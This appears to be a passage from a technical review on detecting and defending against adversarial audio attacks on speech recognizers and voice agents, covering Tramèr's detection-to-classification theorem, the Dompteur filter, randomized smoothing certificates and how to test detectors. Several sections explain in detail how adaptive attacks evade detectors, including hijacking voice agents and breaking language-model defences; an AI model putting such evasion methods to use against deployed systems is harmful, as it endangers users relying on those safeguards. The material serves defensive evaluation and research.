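The theorem concerns systems that give each input one of a fixed set of labels or refuse it. Such a system is robust on an input x up to distance ε if it labels x itself correctly and if every input within ε of x gets either the correct label or a refusal. The new classifier never refuses. It handles a possibly altered input x̂ in three steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts it, output the label.
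2. If not, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is none, output a random label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The search will always find an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different input, x′, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. The detector is robust up to ε, so any input it accepts within that distance of x has the correct label.

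For example, suppose a recording were a single number, with an honest "stop" at 0 and an honest "go" at 10. The detector accepts anything within 1 of either and refuses the rest. An attacker has to move "stop" by 9 before it passes as "go", so the detector is robust to changes of up to 8, and the classifier should withstand changes of up to 4. If the attacker moves "stop" to 4, the classifier searches within 4 of it, from 0 to 8, and finds accepted inputs only between 0 and 1, all labelled "stop". If the attacker moved it to 5, the classifier would search from 1 to 9, find both a "stop" and a "go", and be unable to choose between them. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

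Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a defender can turn a classifier robust up to ε/2 into a detector robust up to ε by refusing any input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector also refuses unattacked inputs on which the classifier isn't robust. Doubling the size of a sound change adds about 6 decibels, so being able to refuse inputs lets a defender withstand changes about 6 decibels louder.

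### What a strong detection claim implies

Experts would immediately doubt a defence that claimed to label 90% of small colour photos correctly when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range, because the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached about 79% at that limit. A second defence might claim 90% at 8/255 but be able to refuse images. By the theorem, the second claim implies the first, even though it sounds more modest.

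Tramèr applied this check to 14 published image detectors. He calculated each detector's claimed robust accuracy by subtracting its false positive rate, the share of attacks it missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For one detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, leaving 56%. The best known classifier reached 10% at half the distortion. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier more robust than any then known, though none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and many of the detectors later failed against stronger ones.

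The check is a reason to doubt a claim but doesn't refute it, because the implied classifier may be impossibly slow. Even if the search tried only three values for each sample, one second of audio would have 3^16,000 candidates, a number with more than 7,600 digits. A gradient search might find an accepted recording much sooner, but it isn't guaranteed to. Perhaps a classifier with that much computing time could beat every practical one.

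Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, because robust image classifiers seem to be limited more by training data than by computing power. Adversarial training can already make a network label every training photo correctly under attack, but the network still fails on new photos. The construction adds computing time but no data. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) uses Tramèr's result to reduce the amount of data needed, by combining refusal with *transduction*, in which the defender sees the unlabelled test inputs before choosing a model.

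### From labels to transcripts

The first proof doesn't depend on the number of labels, so it still holds if every possible transcript counts as a separate label. But then the detector must reject any recording whose transcript isn't perfect, which is too strict even for speech that hasn't been attacked. If a recognizer gets 5% of words wrong and its errors are independent, it transcribes about 36% of 20-word sentences perfectly.

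The proof also works with a tolerance. Suppose every accepted recording within ε of x has a transcript at most k word edits from what the speaker said. The search then finds such a recording, so the slow recognizer also makes at most k errors. The tolerance grows in the reverse direction. Two transcripts that are each k edits from the truth can differ by 2k, so the detector must allow that much disagreement or it will reject benign speech. An accepted transcript can then be up to 3k edits from the truth, and a single edit can reverse the meaning of a command such as "do not unlock the door."

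*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) describes a related difference between classification and text generation. In classification, a label that disagrees with a robust answer is an error, so a defender can use the disagreement as an alarm, but two different generated texts may both be acceptable. Transcription falls between the two, since "OK" and "okay" are equivalent but "can" and "can't" are not.

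The claims made for speech detectors are usually weaker than the theorem requires. If a detector only ensures that a particular target phrase never gets through, the slow recognizer built from it won't output that phrase under attack, but it may output nonsense. That would still be an improvement over DeepSpeech, which outputs the phrase every time, but a smaller improvement than a recognizer that stays accurate would be. Many speech papers also report mainly an AUC, which doesn't give the error rates at any one threshold. Tramèr had to leave out image detectors for which he had only an AUC for the same reason.

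The proof also needs a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The peak of the change and the square root of its total energy both meet this condition. Audibility doesn't, because some recordings can hide more noise than others, and x̂ may hide more than x does.

Tramèr's definition treats refusing an altered input as a full success. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead penalizes refusal by an amount that depends on how much the input was altered. If a refusal is as harmful as a wrong answer, as it might be for live captions, detecting an attack has no advantage over resisting it.

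### Dompteur: making the attack audible

Many speech papers fall back on a weaker goal, which is to make attacks succeed only with noise that people can hear. The arguments for WaveGuard's two strongest alterations and for the combined detectors of 2026 both rest on this goal. *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) describes a recognizer built around the same goal, without a detector.

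Dompteur splits a recording into short frames and frequency bands. For each band in each frame, it estimates the quietest sound a person could hear, using a hearing model from the MPEG-1 audio standard that accounts for loud sounds masking quieter ones nearby. It deletes everything below that level plus a margin. A margin of 0 decibels removes only what people can't hear, and a larger margin also removes faint audible sound. A second filter keeps only frequencies from 200 to 7,000 hertz.

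Eisenhofer and colleagues then trained a Kaldi recognizer from scratch on the filtered speech, so that it would learn not to depend on the missing sound. Filtering the recordings raised ordinary Kaldi's word error rate from 5.90% to 8.74%, which shows that it does depend on that sound. Dompteur's error rate was 6.10% on filtered recordings and 6.33% on unfiltered ones.

Attacks that hide their noise below the hearing threshold failed completely against Dompteur, because one of its filters deletes that noise. The adaptive attack calculates gradients through both filters. Its goal was to make the recognizer transcribe each of 50 recordings, about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". For each recording, the table uses the quietest successful attack across four step sizes. The signal-to-noise ratio is averaged over short segments, and a negative value means the noise has more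 energy than the speech.

| System | Successful attacks | Mean signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | Quietest attack (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, noise not hidden | 50 of 50 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Kaldi, noise hidden | 37 of 50 | 8.7 | 18.5 |
| Dompteur, margin 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 | 10.6 |
| Dompteur, margin 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 | 5.5 |
| Dompteur, margin 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 | 3.2 |
| Dompteur, margin 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 | −13.6 |
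| Dompteur, margin 14 | 0 of 50 | – | – |

Eisenhofer and colleagues report that Dompteur forces an attacker to add 24.33 decibels more noise on average. They got that number by comparing the 37 hidden attacks on Kaldi with the only two attacks that succeeded against Dompteur at a margin of 12. At a margin of 0, which best matches the idea of removing only inaudible sound, every attack succeeded, with noise only 2.4 decibels louder than in the unhidden attacks on Kaldi. So most of the protection comes from deleting sound that people can hear. The researchers recommend a margin of at least 12, which raises the word error rate on ordinary speech by at least 1.82 percentage points.

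The many failures at high margins seem to reflect a weak search more than a strong system. The attack had no limit on its noise, so a good enough search should always succeed. Eisenhofer and colleagues show that the search had stopped improving by 2,000 steps, but it may have been stuck. It sets the gradient to zero for every sound the filter deletes, so the gradient can't indicate that making a deleted sound slightly louder would bring it back. Larger steps can get past this problem, and they did help. At a margin of 9, the attack succeeded 4 times with the smallest step size and 23 times with the largest. An attack that uses a smooth approximation of the filter might succeed more often and with less noise.

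### Does it help if people can hear the attack?

To find out whether people notice the noise, Eisenhofer and colleagues asked 355 people online to rate the sound quality of the original recordings, deliberately degraded copies, attacks on Kaldi with hidden noise, and attacks on Dompteur with margins of 0, 6 and 12. The version people heard explained about three quarters of the variation in ratings, and attacks on Dompteur were easy to tell from both the originals and the attacks on Kaldi.

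This shows that people hear the difference when they have the original for comparison and are listening for quality. A victim has no original and may be busy with something else. The test also didn't measure whether listeners would recognize the noise as an attack, and someone who hears static from a television will probably assume the television is faulty.

Often nobody listens to the audio that a speech recognizer receives. A phone can pick up a command in an empty room, and a company may transcribe thousands of hours of calls that no employee hears. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) describes voice agents whose microphones are always open and which turn sound directly into spoken actions, without a transcript that someone could inspect. Someone uploading hateful speech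 past a filter can also tolerate audible noise, as long as the audience can still understand the words.

An attack can also make a large change that still sounds natural, as the one by Liao and colleagues does by rebuilding the speech. Dompteur would probably leave much of such a change in place, because it lies in sound that people can hear.

The best reply to these objections is that no defence can stop an attacker from playing the command aloud. An adversarial example is more dangerous than a spoken command mainly because it is harder to notice, and it loses much of that advantage if it contains loud noise. If an attacker tries to reach thousands of phones through a popular video, some viewers will probably notice a burst of static, and the video remains as evidence. Evading the defence also takes more skill and computing time.

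Still, static is less suspicious than a voice saying "unlock the front door". Eisenhofer and colleagues describe a stricter goal for defences, which is to make attackers change the audio so much that a listener hears the target phrase itself. Until a defence achieves that, it offers reasonable protection for a phone in its owner's hand but almost none for an archive of recorded calls.

### What can a defender prove?

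Noise figures from attacks can always fall when someone finds a better attack. A *certificate* can't, because it is a proof that no change up to a certain size, however the attacker computes it, will alter the output. The usual method for large networks is *randomized smoothing*. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the recording, classifies each copy and outputs the most common answer. If a share p of the noisy copies gets that answer, no change smaller than

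R = σ · z(p)

can alter the outcome. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each sample, and z(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of its squared samples. The proof works because a small change to the recording shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the old and new clouds overlap and few votes can switch.

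In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certified a classifier that sorts one-second clips into 12 keyword classes. It labelled about 92% of clips correctly with some certified radius, but the median radius was tiny, at 84 decibels below the speech with the weakest random noise and 66 decibels below it with the strongest. Olivier and Raj's untargeted attack on Whisper needed noise 40 decibels below the speech, which has about 400 times the energy of the larger median certified change.

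The strongest random noise was 34 decibels below the speech, and the certificate covers only changes another 32 decibels quieter. This gap arises because random noise adds energy to all 16,000 samples, while the certificate limits the total change across them to about 3.2 times the typical noise in one sample. The gap widens with longer recordings, and for five-second clips of environmental sounds the best median was 73 decibels.

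These radii are the largest that 10,000 noisy copies can certify at this noise level, so for at least half of the clips every copy must have received the same label. Stronger noise would certify larger radii, but to cover changes 40 decibels below the speech, the classifier would have to work with random noise only 8 decibels below the speech.

The guarantee also applies only where the defender adds the noise, so a certificate for noise added to frequency features does not directly cover changes to the waveform. Processing after the noise is added can also lower certified accuracy, which fell from 92% to 80% on keywords when the program clipped loud samples.

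Transcripts are harder to certify by voting than keywords because noisy copies of a recording rarely produce the same transcript. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 copies typically gave 100 different transcripts when the noise was 15 decibels below the speech. They therefore aligned the transcripts of 16 copies and voted on each word. To keep the recognizer accurate in noise, they either trained it further on noisy speech or cleaned each copy with a speech-enhancement program.

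They attacked DeepSpeech 2 adaptively, using EOT with 16 draws and the crude form of BPDA for the enhancement:

| Defence | Word error rate without attack | Signal-to-noise ratio of the targeted attack (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 |
| Weaker noise, further training | 11% | 14 |
| Weaker noise, enhancement | 17% | 10 |
| Stronger noise, further training | 14% | 8 |
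| Stronger noise, enhancement | 31% | 5 |

Smoothing forced the attacker to add 13 to 22 decibels more noise than without a defence. By Tramèr's theorem, a detector might force the attacker to add about 6 decibels more, for a total of 19 to 28. Evading WaveGuard's two strongest alterations took about 29 decibels more noise than without a defence. This is slightly above that range, which fits the other signs that the attack on them was too weak. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of DeepSpeech, speech collections and measures of noise.

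None of the figures in this table is a guarantee. Olivier and Raj proved that a certificate for transcripts is possible. Suppose that when noise is added to a recording, the transcript's word error rate, measured against a reference sentence, stays below a chosen limit with probability p above one half. Then it will still stay below that limit more than half the time after any change to the recording smaller than R. But they couldn't compute such certificates, because each sentence would need tens of thousands of passes through the recognizer. Shamsaie and Modarressi overstate this work when they write that it certified transcripts.

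Shamsaie and Modarressi avoid the problem of wording by certifying meaning. A separate judge sorts the voice agent's replies into a finite set of classes, and the certificate guarantees that the class won't change. With 1,000 noisy copies, they certified 47% of decisions against changes of size 0.5 in the codec's internal representation of the sound. The largest size they could certify was 0.616, which corresponds to noise about 26 decibels below the threshold of audibility. Their attacks used noise right at that threshold, so the certificate doesn't cover them.

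Those attacks hijacked the undefended agent 91.7% of the time and a version trained with noise 8.3% of the time. The 8.3% figure was measured in tests and is not backed by a certificate. The attack also used the crude form of BPDA to pass gradients through the codec's codebooks. Prescott and colleagues found that a better gradient through codebooks made attacks much stronger, so the true success rate against the noise-trained version may be higher.

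A defender can also turn a certificate into a detector by rejecting every recording that the system can't certify. Under Tramèr's theorem, this doubles the size of the changes the defense covers. For the keyword classifier, the limit would move from 66 to 60 decibels below the speech, and the detector could reject up to half of the unaltered clips.

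## How should a detector be designed and tested?

Certificates for speech cover only very quiet changes to the audio, so evidence that a detector works still comes mainly from people trying to defeat it. The value of that evidence depends on what the attackers knew and how strong their attack was.

### Why assume that the attacker knows the detector?

A released detector stays the same until its next update, but an attacker can study it for months and needs only one method that works. Testing a detector on older attacks can't show how well it will detect attacks that people later design against it.

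The attacker will probably also find out how the detector works. Engineers change jobs, researchers publish, and people can take apart the software on a phone. Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883 and holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies this principle to adversarial examples. It argues that defenders can't reasonably expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even when attackers can't see the model itself.

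They do allow small secrets, provided the defender can easily replace them after a leak and an attacker cannot work them out by sending queries. Random noise drawn afresh for each recording meets both conditions. A secret threshold fails the second, because an attacker can find it by probing. The choice of mel inversion over filtering fails the first, because the company needs a new detector if it leaks.

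### The case for a weaker attacker

Some researchers, especially those who study network intrusion detectors, think this standard is unrealistic. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry and could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients and that companies don't build these systems for outsiders to query. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks take a lot of resources and achieve little in that field.

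Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) make a similar case for image classifiers in *PubDef*. They trained a classifier to resist only attacks computed on publicly available models. Under the strongest such attack, it labelled 62% of photos correctly, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained classifier. On unaltered photos, its accuracy was 78%, only two points below an undefended model's. Training a model to resist an attacker who knows everything about it can therefore leave it less protected against the attackers it actually faces.

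These arguments are weaker for speech. Many recognizers are free to download, and voice assistants accept queries from anyone who can speak to them. An attacker can also change each audio sample freely, whereas the features of network traffic constrain one another. Hussain and colleagues describe an attack called Devil's Whisper, whose designers used a substitute model to compute commands hidden in music. When they played the music to commercial assistants, 98% of the target commands worked. The designers were researchers, so this doesn't contradict Apruzzese and colleagues, but it shows that attackers can attack a closed product without seeing inside it. Criminals may also have avoided gradients only because simpler methods still work.

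Even so, a detector that stops only common attacks is worth something. Most attackers would probably run a published program before they wrote their own, and such a detector would force them to learn more or give up. The benefit lasts until someone publishes a program that evades the detector. The practical dispute is therefore mostly about what a designer may claim after each kind of test:

| Test | What a good result supports |
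|---|---|
| Oblivious attack | The detector catches attacks from the tested programs while attackers ignore it |
| Attack computed on a substitute detector | Secrecy helps for as long as it lasts |
| Black-box attack | The detector resists this method up to the number of queries tried |
| Informed attack on the whole system | The best attack tried needs this much noise, and a better one may need less |
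| Certificate | No change up to this size works on the recordings covered |

The last row is limited too, because such proofs generally cover specific examples and not the next recording that arrives.

Carlini and Wagner included oblivious attackers in their 2017 study only to show that some detectors fail even against them. In the 2019 guide, they regret not saying so clearly and ask researchers not to cite the study to justify such tests. Tramèr and colleagues recommend moving results against oblivious attacks to an appendix. An operator who mainly expects copied attacks still needs these results, but they aren't evidence of security.

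### Building the attack

Most of the steps below come from Carlini and colleagues, who warn against following their checklist blindly. A useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences fail at least one.

The designer should start by stating the threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, no experiment could contradict the claim that the detector works. For speech, the designer should specify whether the attacker wants a particular phrase or just a wrong transcript, whether the sound arrives as a file or through the air, how many queries the attacker can send, how loud the noise may be, and whether causing a false alarm counts as a successful attack. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* examined 30 security papers and found that the threat model was at least partly inappropriate in more than half of them.

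The designer should settle every detail of the detector before the final attack. Athalye and colleagues compare that attack to the test data in machine learning, which engineers set aside until the end. If the designer changes the detector in response to the attack, they should test the new version with a new attack.

The attack should cover the whole system with as simple a loss as possible, because each extra term can make the search go wrong. Tramèr and colleagues show this with an image detector that makes two checks. It flags an image if random noise changes the classifier's answer too much, or if changing the answer on purpose takes too many small steps. Its designers attacked it using a loss that added four terms and weighted only one of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered an image until the classifier gave it a wrong label with very high confidence, then moved it back towards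 the original until it passed both checks. On small colour photos, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero without setting off the detector.

The loss also has to measure what the attacker wants. Another defence had a separate detector for each label and used only the one for the label the classifier chose. Its designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong labels' detectors, so it could satisfy the "dog" detector while the classifier answered "cat". Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong label at a time. With 5% of benign images flagged, the system's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. For a speech detector that compares transcripts, a suitable loss is lowest when both transcripts contain the target phrase with no more wrong letters than the detector allows.

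If the detector makes random choices, the tester should first fix them to a single value. If an attack still fails, the attack itself is faulty. The tester can then bring the randomness back gradually, using expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages each step of the attack over several random draws. Tramèr and colleagues used EOT against a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. The classifier's accuracy was 35% under an attack that ignored the randomness and 15% when each step averaged 40 draws.

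An attack on a randomized defence works better when every step accounts for the randomness than when several finished attacks are averaged. One such defence blends each image with randomly chosen others. Its designers tested it by computing several separate attacks and averaging the results, which left the classifier about 57% accurate. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of the attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the same classifier without the defence.

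### Checking that the attack works

An adaptive attack should do much better than an oblivious one, since the attacker knows more. The designers of the blending defence reported 63% accuracy under the oblivious attack and 57% under the adaptive one. Tramèr and colleagues took that small difference as a warning sign.

Tests should compare attacks recording by recording. Suppose two attacks each evade a detector on 60 of 100 recordings. If they never fail on the same recording, an attacker who tries both evades the detector on all 100, but a table of averages would still show 60% for each attack.

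One way to check an attack is to remove the limit on the noise it can add. Unless the detector blocks the target phrase no matter who says it, the attack should then always succeed, because the attacker could turn the recording into ordinary speech that contains the phrase. The published attacks on the temporal-dependency detector failed this check, and readers could have seen that in the paper.

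The tester should also double the number of steps and see whether the result changes. Hardly any real attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested a group of image classifiers trained to disagree with one another, which its designers had attacked with only ten steps:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Designers' result | 48% |
| Larger steps | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
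| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Second, different kind of attack added | 5% |
| Second attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Known attack techniques were enough to eliminate most of the apparent robustness. The designers had tested with several attacks, but three were nearly identical, so when one failed, the others were likely to fail too.

A tester who has written a new attack should first check that it can beat a detector known to be weak. For speech, the temporal-dependency detector is a good choice, because a working attack should evade it with about 1 decibel of extra noise. An attack that can't do that is no use for testing a new detector.

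Almost none of the defences re-examined in 2017 had faced an adaptive attack from their designers, compared with about a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. The 2020 defences still failed, so including such an attack in a paper isn't enough. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same flaw in evaluations of language-model defences. They broke 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

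### Reporting the result

An attack with no noise limit should succeed 100% of the time, so the designer should report the median noise it needed, with and without the detector on the same recordings, and a curve of its success rate at each noise level. An AUC measured at one arbitrary noise limit hides how much noise the attack needs, as the results for mel inversion showed.

The report should also give the share of attacks caught at a very low false positive rate. Hussain and colleagues write that recognizers used by the public need an extremely low rate, and they report catching nearly all targeted oblivious attacks without any false alarms. But they tested only 100 recordings. If a detector flags a share f of honest speech, the chance that it flags none of n recordings is

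(1 − f)ⁿ

A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 100 honest recordings, so a clean result on a test of that size can't rule out a rate of almost 3% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with that confidence takes about 3,000 honest recordings without a false alarm, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Honest speech is easy to collect, so designers have little excuse for testing on only 100 recordings.

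Finally, the designer should release the code and the trained models, and invite others to attack them. Carlini and colleagues report that when Athalye and Carlini examined the defences of 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. They also estimate that for every ten papers that propose defences, only one re-tests earlier ones. Releasing the code for the designer's own attack is just as important, because the mistakes are usually in that code. Publishing attacks carries some risk, but Tramèr and colleagues told the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing, and twelve replied and confirmed the results.

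### An AUC of 0.95 that misleads

Suppose a company builds a detector that adds a faint random echo to each recording and compares the transcripts from before and after. It tests the detector on 200 benign recordings and 200 oblivious attacks, and reports an AUC of 0.95. The AUC is still 0.90 under the company's own adaptive attack, so the company calls the detector robust.

The 0.95 may be perfectly correct. If the scores of honest and adversarial recordings follow bell curves of equal width, whose averages lie d standard deviations apart, the AUC is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d/√2. An AUC of 0.95 means that d is about 2.33. On the earlier hypothetical service, with a million commands and 10 attacks a day, the company would then have these choices:

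| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms a day | Attacks caught a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 50,000 | 7.5 |
| 1% | 50% | 10,000 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 22% | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| 0.001% | 3% | 10 | 0.3 |

If the company can tolerate only ten false alarms a day, the detector catches about one attack every four days. The company also can't confirm that it has reached that false alarm rate, because 200 benign recordings are far too few to measure it. Real scores rarely follow neat bell curves, so another detector with the same AUC could do better or worse.

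The adaptive result is a bigger problem. An outsider downloads the code and fixes the echo to a single value, but the company's attack still evades the detector on only 60% of recordings. Removing the noise limit doesn't raise that to 100%, so the attack must be broken. The outsider finds that the attack uses the crude form of BPDA, which is unnecessary here. An echo only adds a delayed, quieter copy of the sound, so it has an exact gradient.

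The outsider replaces the approximation with the exact gradient, averages over ten echoes at each step, and keeps doubling the number of steps until the noise stops falling. Every recording now produces the target phrase and passes the detector. The median peak of the noise is 100 units on the 16-bit scale, compared with 80 without the detector, an increase of about 2 decibels.

The company can still say that its detector catches half of all copied attacks at a 1% false positive rate, if a larger test confirms that rate. But it can't call the detector robust and shouldn't rely on it to protect a door lock.

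### Designing the detector

A detector should have few parts, and each should measure something that the attacker can't change without adding a lot of noise. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* warns that needless complexity gives attackers more to exploit and makes a system slower, but it also notes that a model that relies on only a few features may be easier to evade than one designed with attackers in mind.

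Tramèr and colleagues give another example of weak parts, a defence that takes a majority vote among three image classifiers that store numbers at different levels of precision. They reduced its accuracy to 1.5% with a very simple loss, the average of the three outputs. Adding parts is worthwhile only if evading one makes it harder to evade the others. Chen and colleagues, who monitored attention in audio-language models, recommend combining complementary signals. A designer can check whether a part helps by removing it and repeating the adaptive attack. If the attack still needs at least as much noise, the part only adds computation and false alarms.

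Choosing parts whose gradients a tester can calculate also helps. A capable attacker will find an approximation when gradients are hard to calculate, so a detector that is hard to test properly mainly misleads its designers. Tramèr and colleagues trusted their final figures for the defence with one detector per label partly because the defence was simple. Doubling the attack's steps and starting from ten random points lowered the defence's accuracy by only one more percentage point.

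The stronger parts of a detector can be slower. In Hussain and colleagues' tests on an ordinary processor, DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds to transcribe an average recording. Filtering added 0.04 seconds, mel inversion 0.57 and LPC 0.78, not counting the second transcription. An extra half-second would hardly matter for an archive of calls, but users of a voice assistant might notice it.

### Setting the threshold for real traffic

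A threshold chosen on the test recordings will look better than it is. The designer should choose it on separate recordings and check it on speech from the people who will use the system, including children, people with strong accents and people in noisy kitchens. The operator needs to repeat the check whenever the recognizer changes, because an update can shift every score.

Benign and adversarial test recordings should come from the same sources. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* describes a detector of malicious phone apps that caught 96% of them when the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, but 85% when all the apps came from Google's store. One of its most useful clues in the first test had been the address of Google's store. A speech detector could likewise learn to recognize, say, a file format if all the adversarial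 recordings had passed through it and the benign ones hadn't.

One threshold may not suit every command. Missing an attack that plays a song does little harm, so a loose threshold for that command would spare users many false alarms. A stricter threshold makes sense for unlocking a door.

### Staying safe when the detector misses

No published speech detector reliably stops an informed attacker, so the rest of the system has to limit what a false transcript can do. The simplest safeguard is to ask for confirmation before any risky action, such as making a payment or opening a lock. The confirmation should use a separate channel, such as a tap on the owner's phone. A spoken "yes" is weaker, because an attacker who can produce one false phrase can probably produce another.

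If 1% of the million daily commands are risky, requiring a tap for each means 10,000 taps a day, about as many interruptions as a detector with a 1% false positive rate would cause. But the taps interrupt users only for risky commands, and the protection doesn't depend on how well the attacker hides the noise.

Confirmation also protects against attacks that no detector of adversarial examples would notice. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. Someone could shout "open the door" through a window, and the detector would be right to accept the recording as ordinary speech.

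The system should also limit what attackers can learn from it. It can refuse a recording without revealing the detector's score, and block accounts that send many nearly identical recordings. These measures don't stop an attacker who has a copy of the detector, but they make probing a closed service slower and easier to notice.

A company that transcribes recorded calls can't ask the speaker for confirmation, because the speaker is no longer there. It can instead keep the original audio, have people listen to a random sample of recordings, flagged or not, and require someone to check the recording before a transcript leads to a serious decision. The random sample would also help the company estimate how many attacks its detector misses, although listeners may not hear the quietest ones.
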